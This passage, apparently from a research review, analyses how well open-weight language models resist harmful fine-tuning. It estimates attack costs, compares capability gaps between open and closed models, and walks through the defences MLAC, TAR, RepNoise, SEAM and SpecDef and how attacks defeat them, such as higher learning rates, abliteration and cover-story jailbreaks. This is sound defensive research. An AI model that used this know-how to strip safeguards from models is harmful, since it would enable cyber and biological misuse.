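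In the longest attacks in the literature, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of about 7 billion weights, built without dangerous training data, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. An attack of that length takes about 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations. If a modern data-centre processor sustains 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40 percent of its advertised maximum, the attack takes 8.75 hours on one processor. At 2 dollars an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures for editing GLM-5.3, it costs 17.50 dollars.

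This is a low estimate, since it assumes efficient software and an attack that works the first time. A budget of 200 dollars would pay for eleven such attempts, or for one with very inefficient software. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker can cut the time to minutes by renting more processors. Sixty-four would finish the example in about eight minutes, at the same total price if splitting the work loses no efficiency.

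The table applies the same assumptions to larger models. The last column gives the cost of training from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 2.

| Weights used per token | 500 steps | 10,000 steps | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $0.88 | $17.50 | $117,000 |
| 70 billion | $8.75 | $175 | $1.2 million |
| 700 billion | $87.50 | $1,750 | $11.7 million |

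The costs rise in proportion to model size because the table uses the same number of steps for every model. This may overstate the cost of attacking larger models. They usually learn more from each example, so an attacker may need fewer steps to restore what the defender removed. If the number of steps halved with each tenfold increase in size, attacking the largest model would cost 25 times as much as attacking the smallest, not 100 times.

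Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion at a time needs only about seven times as much computation per token as the 7-billion-weight model. It still needs far more memory, because all its weights have to be available. At two bytes per weight, they take up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each before any training began. For models of this size, getting access to enough connected processors and knowing how to run them may be bigger obstacles than the price.

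### Step counts in defence papers and in outside tests

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and originally claimed that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to Qi and colleagues, the claim rested on tests with 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The 2025 version reduced the claim to hundreds of steps.

The lower figure is closer to what other researchers have found. Casper and colleagues concluded from a literature review that the best defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when someone other than their designers attacks them. Within dozens of steps, attackers can undo ordinary safety training and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

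Some of the gap between designers' results and outside results comes from using different units. Casper and colleagues compare the "thousands or tens of thousands of examples" in defence papers with several hundred steps in outside tests. In batches of 32, 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps, so some of these claims are closer than they look. The difference in units doesn't explain the gap for TAR, whose designers also counted steps.

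The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues trained a TAR-protected model with 8 billion weights on hazardous biology and counted the steps until it scored over 60 percent on the WMDP biology questions. At the lowest of five learning rates, the model scored only 31 percent when the attack ended after 510 steps. At a rate five times higher, the attack succeeded in about 126 steps, and at the two highest rates it took about 66. A researcher who tested only the lowest rate could therefore truthfully report that the model resisted 500 steps of fine-tuning.

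An attacker who started with the lowest rate and moved up would succeed on the second attempt, after 636 steps in total. At 30,000 tokens per step, that would cost a little over a dollar. TAR did slow the attack down, since the fastest attack on the unprotected model took only 10 steps. But the attack is still very cheap at six or seven times the original cost.

### The cheapest substitute sets a ceiling

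The attacker wants a capability and usually doesn't care which model provides it. If undoing a defence costs more than getting the same capability another way, the attacker will choose the other way. This puts a ceiling on what any defence in the weights can achieve:

$$C_{\text{ceiling}} = \min(C_{\text{scratch}},\ C_{\text{distillation}},\ C_{\text{other model}})$$

C_scratch is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. C_distillation is the cost of distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. C_other model is the cost of obtaining and adapting a different model that has no effective defence. A stronger defence can raise the attacker's cost only up to C_ceiling.

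Training from scratch sets a high ceiling on how much a defence can make an attacker spend. Even the 10,000-step attack uses only 0.015 percent as many tokens as training on 2 trillion, so defences have a lot of room to improve before they reach the ceiling. They probably could not get close, though, because a defended model already knows grammar, general science and how to follow instructions, and an attacker only has to add what is missing. The ceiling also falls over time, while the released weights stay the same. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell fourfold each year, a model that costs 10 million dollars today would cost about 160,000 dollars in three years.

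Distillation can be much cheaper than training from scratch, but the attacker needs a stronger model that will give the relevant answers. Rosati and colleagues' threat model leaves out attackers who can afford either method, but a developer deciding whether a release is safe has to consider them.

The easiest option for attackers is often an undefended model. GLM-5.3 can build working cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and Fasano and colleagues judge that Zhipu released it without meaningful safeguards. Suppose another developer had released an equally capable model in October 2026 with a perfect defence against fine-tuning for cyberattacks. Attackers could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead and used a cover story to get past its refusals, so the defence would hardly have hindered them.

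### How long a defended model stays ahead

A defence on a very capable model is worth more while no undefended model can match it. The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long that lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind when they came out.

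Other measurements give similar results. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. The gap in cyber ability seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found the previous version, GLM-5.2, to be four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

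These figures imply that a defence is worth more to some developers than to others. A company that published the weights of a leading closed model would give attackers something they could not otherwise download for several months, so a defence could matter a great deal during that time. The developer of the best open-weight model has a smaller lead. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo are about three months apart, so if Kimi had a perfect defence and Ergo had none, an attacker who switched to Ergo would lose at most about three months of progress. Defending a model that is already behind an undefended competitor would prevent very little deliberate misuse.

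A general index can mislead here, because an attacker needs a particular ability. Two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in biology, especially if the developer of one has removed that knowledge. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would put open-weight models further behind the true frontier, but it wouldn't change what an attacker can download.

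The ceiling also depends on what other developers do. If every leading open-weight developer used a good defence, attackers would have to either break a defence or use an older model. But a single developer who releases a capable model without a defence can lower the ceiling for everyone. A developer may therefore see little benefit in paying for a defence alone, even if all developers would benefit from doing so together.

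### Safety and security need different levels of resistance

The ceiling argument applies to deliberate attackers. A developer may also want to stop ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident, which can happen even when they fine-tune on harmless examples. Qi and colleagues distinguish this safety problem from the security problem of stopping deliberate attackers, as do Rosati and colleagues.

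For safety, average results are a reasonable measure, because the user isn't searching for settings that break the defence. The safeguards need to survive fine-tuning with typical settings, which might mean a few hundred to a few thousand steps. A defence that a determined attacker could remove in an hour could be good enough. It also matters less that undefended models exist, since a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records has no reason to look for an unsafe one. But the hospital does need harmless training to work, so Rosati and colleagues' own defence, which blocks training on all data, is of limited use to it.

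A defence is secure only if even the cheapest successful attack costs more than the attacker can spend. Under the assumptions in the table, to stop anyone with less than 10,000 dollars, a model with 7 billion weights would have to withstand about 170 billion tokens of fine-tuning, or 5.7 million steps. A model that uses 700 billion weights per token would have to withstand about 57,000 steps. Outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps, mostly on small models.

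No level of resistance will stop a government that can train its own model. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that even a defence that takes a substantial training budget to overcome would deter only attackers with little skill and few resources, and would not stop a state from developing weapons.

### What a burglary rating can and cannot teach

Qi and colleagues compare defences for open-weight models with burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers only that kind of attacker, those tools and that length of time, so a buyer can decide whether that protection is enough for a jewellery shop or a bank.

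A model could be rated in a similar way. The rating might state that experts using supervised fine-tuning, with up to 300 million tokens of data and 1,000 dollars of computing time, including failed attempts, could not raise the model's WMDP biology score above 40 percent. This claim would be narrow, but a developer could compare it with the attackers it expects. Readers could also see that nobody had tested weight editing or larger budgets. A better attack could still make the rating obsolete.

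Models differ from safes in some important ways. A fifteen-minute delay is useful for a safe because an alarm may bring a guard or the police before the burglar finishes, but nobody interrupts an attacker working on a private copy of a model. An attacker who ruins a downloaded model can also start again with a fresh copy, whereas a burglar has only one safe to open. A rating for a model therefore has to measure the total resources an attack requires, and whoever sets it should assume that the most capable attacker might share the unlocked model.

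### Whether modest cost increases are worthwhile

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) already treated raising the cost of harmful fine-tuning as a worthwhile goal. It says that blocking harmful tasks complements other access controls and can give developers more confidence, even if it isn't sufficient alone. Casper and colleagues argue that a defence can do no more than raise the cost, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

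A small increase in cost can still stop people who would misuse a model on impulse or who lack the skill to recover from a failed attempt. It can also delay misuse, and even a few months may be valuable. Anthropic initially gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available. The example shows what defenders can do with a short delay, but not that a defence in the weights could provide one, because Anthropic gained this time by keeping the weights private.

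Small increases in the cost of harmful fine-tuning would probably deter few attackers, because they currently pay little for it compared with their other expenses. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that users had not yet updated, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. A criminal who will pay that for a single attack would hardly notice an extra 20 or 200 dollars to remove a safeguard. Developing a biological weapon involves laboratory work that could cost far more, so the price of fine-tuning is even less likely to deter someone from trying.

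A modest increase in cost may also help less if people share the models they unlock, as many do after removing a model's refusals. Fewer people are likely to publish a model they have trained on weapons research, and hosting sites have stronger reasons to remove one. A defence that keeps knowledge from such research out of a model could therefore force more attackers to do the fine-tuning themselves, and some would fail.

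## Can a model be trained in advance to resist harmful fine-tuning?

A defence built in before release works only if the model behaves normally in ordinary use and its weights are a bad starting point for harmful training. Researchers have looked for such weights in several ways, the oldest of which is to simulate harmful fine-tuning during training.

### Simulating the attacker

*Self-Destructing Models* introduced this idea in 2022 with a method called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), which trains a model in two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by copying the current weights and training the copy on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop measures how well the attacked copy does that task, then moves the original weights in a direction that would have made the attack less effective. MLAC then discards the copy and starts again with a new simulated attack.

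In simplified form, the two loops solve this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{sim}}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(A(\theta)\big)$$

A is a simulated attacker drawn from the set 𝒜_sim, and A(θ) denotes the weights it reaches from θ. ℒ_harm is the error on the harmful task, and ℒ_keep is the error on the task the developer wants to keep. Older methods measured ℒ_harm on the released model, at θ, but a model can have a high error there and still learn the harmful task in a few steps. MLAC measures the error at A(θ), after the simulated attack has begun, and averages it over the K steps of the attack.

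MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker by tuning its learning rate and output layer to make the attack as effective as possible. When a harmful task has only two possible answers, the outer loop could raise the error by teaching the model to give the wrong answer every time, but a real attacker would then only need to reverse the answers. MLAC therefore applies the best simple correction to the copy's outputs before it measures the error.

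The task to keep in the experiment was identifying a person's profession from a short professional biography, and the task to block was identifying their gender. The researchers chose to block gender identification partly because a government could use similar tools to search text for members of a minority. They replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a network with random weights could identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy after seeing ten examples. The model was BERT-tiny, a very small language model with about 4 million weights.

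Each attacker got 50 attempts with different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and frozen layers, and could use the test data to choose the best attempt. The paper measured the head start that the model gave the attacker:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f}\,\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f}\,\mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)$$

f is a fine-tuning procedure, D_n is a set of n examples, θ^r is a network with random weights, and ℳ is the score on the harmful task. The defence succeeds completely if the difference is zero or less, because the attacker might as well start from scratch.

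MLAC came close to that. At every amount of data tested, the protected model learned to identify gender about as well as the random network did, and it kept its ability to identify professions. A method that removed information about gender without simulating an attack made no visible difference once fine-tuning began. Training against simulated attacks of only 16 steps protected the model against real attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

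This was a small demonstration. Its standard of success is hard to apply to a modern language model, because an attacker who wants written instructions for something dangerous benefits from the model's general command of language, which the developer has to preserve. The study left several cases for later work, including larger models, harmful data from other sources, attackers who train add-ons, and fine-tuning for harmless tasks not included in the defence's training.

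### TAR: many simulated attackers and a larger model

In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* applied the same idea to Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The paper's method, TAR, starts by installing an ordinary safeguard. To suppress hazardous knowledge, it assigns a fixed random direction to each token and trains the model until its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) point in those directions on hazardous text. This step alone cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 70.5 percent to 27.3 percent, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks then raised the score to 61.6 percent on average.

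The second phase trains the model against simulated attackers:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{sim}}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(A(\theta)\big)+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

ℒ_TR is low when the attacked copy is still safe. ℒ_retain, which protects general ability, is the usual loss on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The two λ constants set the balance between these losses, and for biology, resistance was weighted four times as heavily as general ability.

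TAR differs from MLAC in what it asks of the attacked copy. MLAC maximizes the attacker's loss. When TAR's designers tried that, the loss shot up at the start of the simulated attack and came down again within a few steps, so the attacker lost almost nothing. They switched to maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens to choose from, so the highest possible entropy is

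$$\ln(128{,}256)\approx 11.76$$

At that level the model is guessing at random. With this target, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step, not only the first few. In one test on hazardous biology, the attacker's loss stayed at or above 7 throughout 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.1 percent for the correct token.

MLAC computes how a small change in the starting weights would carry through the whole simulated attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, A(θ) = θ + δ, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the starting weights. This ignores how a different starting point would change δ, but it makes the method feasible for a model of this size. For biology, TAR used six kinds of simulated attacker. Each trained for 64 steps, and some used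 harmless text before switching to hazardous text. The model went through 750 rounds of this training.

After the original 28 attacks, which ran for up to 5,000 steps, the model protected by TAR averaged 31.3 percent on the biology questions. A later version of the paper corrected errors in the data and code and tested 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The average rose to 35.2 percent, compared with more than 60 percent for each of the four rival defences. On chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR model averaged 27.1 and 28.6 percent, both close to guessing.

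These averages hide some weaknesses. The paper reports that resistance varied against fine-tuning with LoRA-style adapters and against some learning rates not used in TAR's training.

TAR also lowered the model's score on general knowledge outside the blocked subject by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Reducing the weight on resistance from four to one recovered most of the loss for biology, but it also raised the average score after an attack to 39.9 percent.

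The version of TAR that protects refusals was much less successful. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with the TAR model and 72.5 percent with the ordinary model. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4 percent of the time with the TAR model and 14.7 percent with the ordinary one. A developer who used this version would have released a model that was easier to jailbreak before any fine-tuning, and gained only a little resistance to fine-tuning attacks.

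### Representation Noising: hiding what harmful text means

RepNoise, published by Rosati and colleagues in 2024, doesn't simulate an attack. Because ordinary safety training leaves so much for an attacker to build on, RepNoise tries to scramble the model's internal picture of harmful subjects in every layer. Its loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

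The stability term is the usual loss on harmless text, and the ascent term makes harmful answers less probable. The noise term measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it makes those activations carry less information. The coefficients α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

The reasoning behind the noise term comes from information theory. Each layer of a network receives only the previous layer's output, so it can't recover information that has already been lost. If the activations were the same for every harmful text, later layers could not distinguish a question about poison from one about fraud. But this holds only while the weights stay fixed, because an attacker can retrain the early layers to pass the information on again. Rosati and colleagues therefore add a theorem linking low information in the activations to a low probability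 that training reaches harmful weights, but it relies on a simplified model of how training changes the weights.

The noise term made a large difference in their experiments. The table gives harmfulness scores for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model after attacks with BeaverTails questions. All the versions shown scored 0.05 before the attacks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmful examples | No defence | Defence without the noise term | RepNoise |
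|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

Without the noise term, the defence slowed the weakest attack and did almost nothing against the strongest. With it, RepNoise's results barely changed across the whole range of attacks. When the researchers trained the model to continue toxic text, RepNoise also kept toxicity scores at 0.07 or below, while the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.74.

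Further experiments suggest that the defence has to change the model's early layers. When the researchers froze roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers while building the defence, it gave no protection, and an attack with 1,000 examples took the model to 0.73. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a text was harmful. It was less accurate on a model protected by an early version of RepNoise than on the original model, and attacking the protected model did not raise its accuracy. This supports the claim that RepNoise removes some information, though the information could remain in a form too complex for the classifier to detect.

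Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise failed against higher learning rates and some unfamiliar harmful data, and that it was sensitive to the settings used to build it. It also needed a safe answer to pair with each unsafe one, which makes the data more expensive to collect. They expected a more thorough search for settings and a larger dataset to improve it.

### Making harmful training destroy the model

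The self-destructing models of 2022 learn the harmful task slowly when someone attacks them, but despite their name they don't break. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a defence that is meant to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm. SEAM arranges the weights so that each step towards harmful behaviour also reduces the model's general competence.

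SEAM compares two gradients. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. An attacker who takes a small training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_a. The loss on harmless data then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\; g_a\cdot g_b=-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,c$$

where c is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When c is positive, harmful training also improves the model on harmless text. When c is negative, the harmless loss rises with every step, and it rises faster at a higher learning rate. SEAM trains the model to make c as low as possible.

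The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}+\beta\,c$$

ℒ_ul makes harmful answers less probable, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and does more damage to the model. ℒ_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps to keep it stable. Lowering c directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. SEAM avoids this by shifting the weights slightly, computing the gradients again and measuring the change.

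Wang and colleagues built the defence into the same Llama 2 model, using 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary instructions. They then attacked it with 1,000 new harmful examples at five learning rates, repeating each attack 20 times. General ability in the table is the average score on four standard tests. It was 51.6 percent for the original model and 50.8 percent for the protected one before any attack.

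| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, no defence | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At the lower learning rates, the protected model became less capable but kept refusing. At the two highest, it produced strings of disconnected words. High learning rates defeated many earlier defences, so it is useful that they trigger the collapse here. The gradient term seems to cause the collapse. When the researchers gave it a hundredth of its usual weight, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 produced a model that scored 67.5 percent on harmfulness and 47.3 percent on general ability. Training for longer at a low learning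 rate didn't help the attacker either. At a rate of 0.000001, the model was still mostly refusing after 12,500 steps and had collapsed after 50,000.

Wang and colleagues, who designed SEAM, count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 percent and its general ability is above 30 percent. They report that none of their main attacks compromised Llama 2 when it was defended with SEAM, but some of their other results meet both conditions. A defended Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights reached 17.5 percent harmfulness with general ability at 40.4 percent, and one with 8 billion reached 12.6 percent harmfulness with general ability at 35.5 percent. Llama 2 itself reached 11.7 percent harmfulness, with its general ability almost intact, when the attack used categories of harm that the defence had not seen. All three models were far less harmful than undefended models after the same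 attacks, so SEAM still gave substantial protection. But judged by the designers' own criterion, these results don't support the idea that an attacker must always choose between a safe model and a broken one.

Several other recent defences aim for collapse. According to Wang and colleagues, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to repeat a fixed token after that step, while SDD makes the model's answers worse as harmful training proceeds. Token Buncher applies the idea to harmful reinforcement learning.

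### Does collapse count as success?

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* avoided describing defences as self-destruction, partly because a model may need to keep working after harmful training. This need depends on who did the training.

Collapse is a good outcome against a deliberate attacker because it breaks only the attacker's copy of the model. The TAR paper takes a similar view. When its model resisted an attack, the model usually lost some general knowledge as well, and the paper argues that preserving this knowledge is the attacker's problem.

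It is less clear how much the permanence of the damage matters. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, and its general ability rose only from 24.5 to 25.8 percent. But an attacker can take a fresh copy and try a lower learning rate, so collapse protects the model only if no setting makes it harmful before it breaks.

The attacker may also need less general ability than the tests measure. A model could do badly on questions about law and history and still be good enough at writing phishing messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore attacks that target one harmful task while preserving the abilities that task requires. A low score on general tests is good evidence of collapse when the model produces only gibberish, but much weaker evidence when it still writes fluently.

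Collapse can be a serious problem for people with legitimate aims. A company that wants a model to recognize abusive messages, for example, has to train it on them. TAR's designers warn that ordinary users would have to keep hazardous text out of their data or risk a poor model. Someone could also sabotage another organization's model by slipping harmful examples into its training data. Partial damage might be worse than total collapse, because a user would notice gibberish immediately but could easily miss a drop in general ability from 51 to 43 percent.

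SEAM's results on mixed data indicate that a few harmful examples would probably not destroy a user's model, at least at the moderate learning rate tested. In the most contaminated mixture, a fifth of the examples were harmful, and the protected model's general ability stayed at 50.8 percent. Its harmfulness reached 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model, but that is only just below the level that Wang and colleagues count as compromised. The same result shows that harmful data doesn't reliably cause collapse when enough harmless data accompanies it.

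Collapse is therefore a reasonable goal for a defence against deliberate misuse, provided that the harmful ability disappears along with the model's other abilities. It is a poor goal for protecting ordinary users from accidentally removing safeguards, because they need a model that is safe and still works after fine-tuning.

### Each defence fits the attacks its designers chose

MLAC and TAR improve the average result over the attackers in 𝒜_sim, so their value depends on how well the resistance carries over to attacks outside that set. It carries over surprisingly well to longer attacks. MLAC simulated attacks of 16 steps, and its resistance extended to 1,000 steps. TAR simulated 64 steps, and its resistance extended to 500. Lengthening TAR's simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also made the model resist a 1,000-step attack for longer, so a developer can gain some resistance by using more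 computing power.

TAR was less resistant to other changes to the attack. An early version failed against attackers who combined training on harmless text with training on hazardous biology, after which the model scored 58.7 percent on the biology questions. When the designers added a similar attacker to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7 percent. This is good evidence that they could fix a known weakness, but it also suggests that the earlier model was resistant more to the simulated attacks than to harmful training in general. The original tests also missed TAR's weakness to shuffled training examples, because a software fault limited the tests to orders that the simulated attackers had already used.

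RepNoise and SEAM don't simulate whole attacks, but they still depend on their designers' choices. Both use BeaverTails to define what counts as harmful, and their main tests use other examples from the same collection. SEAM is also designed for an attacker who follows the gradient on harmful data. Abliteration instead edits the model's refusal signal directly, and it succeeded against SEAM 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues then trained the protected model on 500 more varied refusals, which reduced abliteration's success rate to 36 percent. A developer can fix weaknesses like this only before releasing the model.

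## Can harmful fine-tuning be made too slow to work?

The evidence for TAR, RepNoise and SEAM comes mainly from experiments, which can't show whether an untried attack would succeed. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. They treat resistance in terms of the convergence rate, which is how quickly training reduces the model's error. If every training run from the released weights were extremely slow, attackers would exhaust their budgets before they succeeded. They built a defence on this principle, then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it.

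### Why sharp curvature forces small steps

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and curvature is how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has only one weight and its loss is ½aθ², a parabola with its minimum at zero. The slope is aθ and the curvature is a, so one training step gives

$$\theta[t+1] = (1-\eta a)\,\theta[t]$$

A learning rate η of 1/a reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/a and 2/a, the weight overshoots the minimum on every step but still gets closer to it. Above 2/a, every step lands further from the minimum than the last, and the loss grows without limit. If a is 100, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02 for training to converge.

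Suppose there is also a second weight, with a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first weight reaches its minimum in one step, but the second covers only 1 percent of its remaining distance per step and takes about 460 steps to get 99 percent of the way. If the first weight's curvature rises from 100 to a million, the learning rate has to drop to about 0.000001, and the second weight takes about 4.6 million steps. One direction with very high curvature can therefore slow training in all the others.

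In a real model, moving one weight also changes the slope along other weights. The Hessian is a table of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The Hessian's singular values measure how much it stretches different directions, and the largest, σ₁, is the sharpest curvature at the current weights. The smoothness constant L is an upper limit on the curvature everywhere, so L is at least σ₁. The best guaranteed learning rate is 1/L, for the same reason that it was 1/a in the example.

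### How many steps training takes

Rosati and colleagues rely on two standard results. One covers ordinary gradient descent on any smooth loss. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the weights the attacker is looking for. Training finds a point where the gradient is no larger than ε within

$$k = \frac{L^2 D^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. The other result assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl without separate valleys. It covers Nesterov's accelerated method, which uses momentum from earlier steps to move faster. That method brings the loss to within ε of its minimum in

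$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps. If L is 100, D is 1 and ε is 0.02, this comes to 99 steps. If L is a million times larger, it comes to 99,999, or about a thousand times as many. The increase is only a thousandfold because the formula contains the square root of L.

The paper calls both formulas lower bounds on the number of steps, but its proofs show how many steps are enough. A guarantee that training will finish within 99,999 steps doesn't stop it from finishing in 50. A defender needs a proof that the attacker must take at least a certain number of steps. Optimization theory has such a result for convex losses. For the hardest of these with a given L, no method that uses only gradients can do much better than Nesterov's. But the attacker's loss may not be one of the hardest. In the example with two weights, if only the steep weight needed to change, training would finish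 in one step no matter how large that weight's curvature was.

Nguyen and colleagues prove bounds of the kind a defender needs, though under strong assumptions. For all but the lowest learning rates, their result has this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta[t+1])-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta[0])-\mathcal{L}^*\big)\;-\;\sum_{i} c_i\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta[i])\rVert^2$$

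The left side is the gap between the current loss and its minimum, ℒ\*. κ is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature, and the cᵢ are positive numbers that depend on the learning rate and the curvature. If κ is a million, the first term on the right is still 99.7 percent of the starting gap after 1,000 steps. The sum subtracted from it grows with the gradients along the way, so the bound guarantees very little if they are large.

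The BECON defence therefore also tries to keep the gradients on harmful data small. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction at every point, which is not true of language models, but it still identifies a weakness in any defence that raises only the curvature.

### Three ways to slow training down

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker down. The first is to place the released weights in a bad local minimum, where the harmful loss is high but any small change to the weights raises it further. They reject this because research on deep networks suggests that such minima are rare and may not always exist. Finding one is also computationally intractable, and an attacker could escape it by adding random noise to the training steps.

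The second way to slow harmful fine-tuning is to increase D, the distance to the weights the attacker wants. In Nesterov's formula, a thousandfold slowdown would need a thousandfold increase in distance. But a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, which is why fine-tuning works quickly. Earlier defences that tried to push the model away from harmful weights were also ineffective.

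The remaining option is to raise L by making the curvature sharper. Rosati and colleagues prefer this option because a defender can raise L as far as they like without changing the model's answers.

Training a model to resist further training is difficult. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) attributes this to defenders relying on the same process they want to obstruct. In its experiments, no training run made the model very hard to fine-tune while preserving its original behaviour, although weights with both properties exist. Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, avoids this problem by calculating the new weights directly.

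### SpecDef: the same answers with sharper curvature

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can compute it in full, let alone adjust it. Rosati and colleagues prove that a defender can control its largest singular value through a single weight matrix W:

$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;\sigma(P)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma(Q)\,c_1c_2$$

P and Q are the parts of the calculation on either side of W, and they depend on the data and the other layers. c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the directions stretched by these matrices align. If either is zero, the bound is uninformative. Otherwise, increasing σ₁(W) raises the lower bound on the curvature in proportion.

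Experiments tested this on networks small enough to compute the whole Hessian. In one network, raising a matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 5,000 raised the Hessian's largest singular value from 1.5 to about 3,500 on average. The theorem concerns the curvature of the network's output, while training depends on the curvature of the loss. The two are closely linked when the model still does badly on the attacker's data, but the link can weaken as the attack nears success.

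SpecDef (spectral deformation) enlarges some of a matrix's singular values and inserts another layer that cancels the change. For example, it could rewrite a network that computes 3x as 0.001 × 3,000x, which gives the same output. If a training step adds 0.001 to the weight in the original network, the output changes from 3x to 3.001x. Adding 0.001 to the small factor in the rewritten network doubles the output to 6x. The same update has 3,000 times the effect, so a learning rate that suited the original network would ruin the rewritten one.

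For a full matrix, SpecDef uses the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, in which V and U rotate the data and Σ contains the singular values. It multiplies the largest of these by a number α to get Σ̃, and splits W into two layers:

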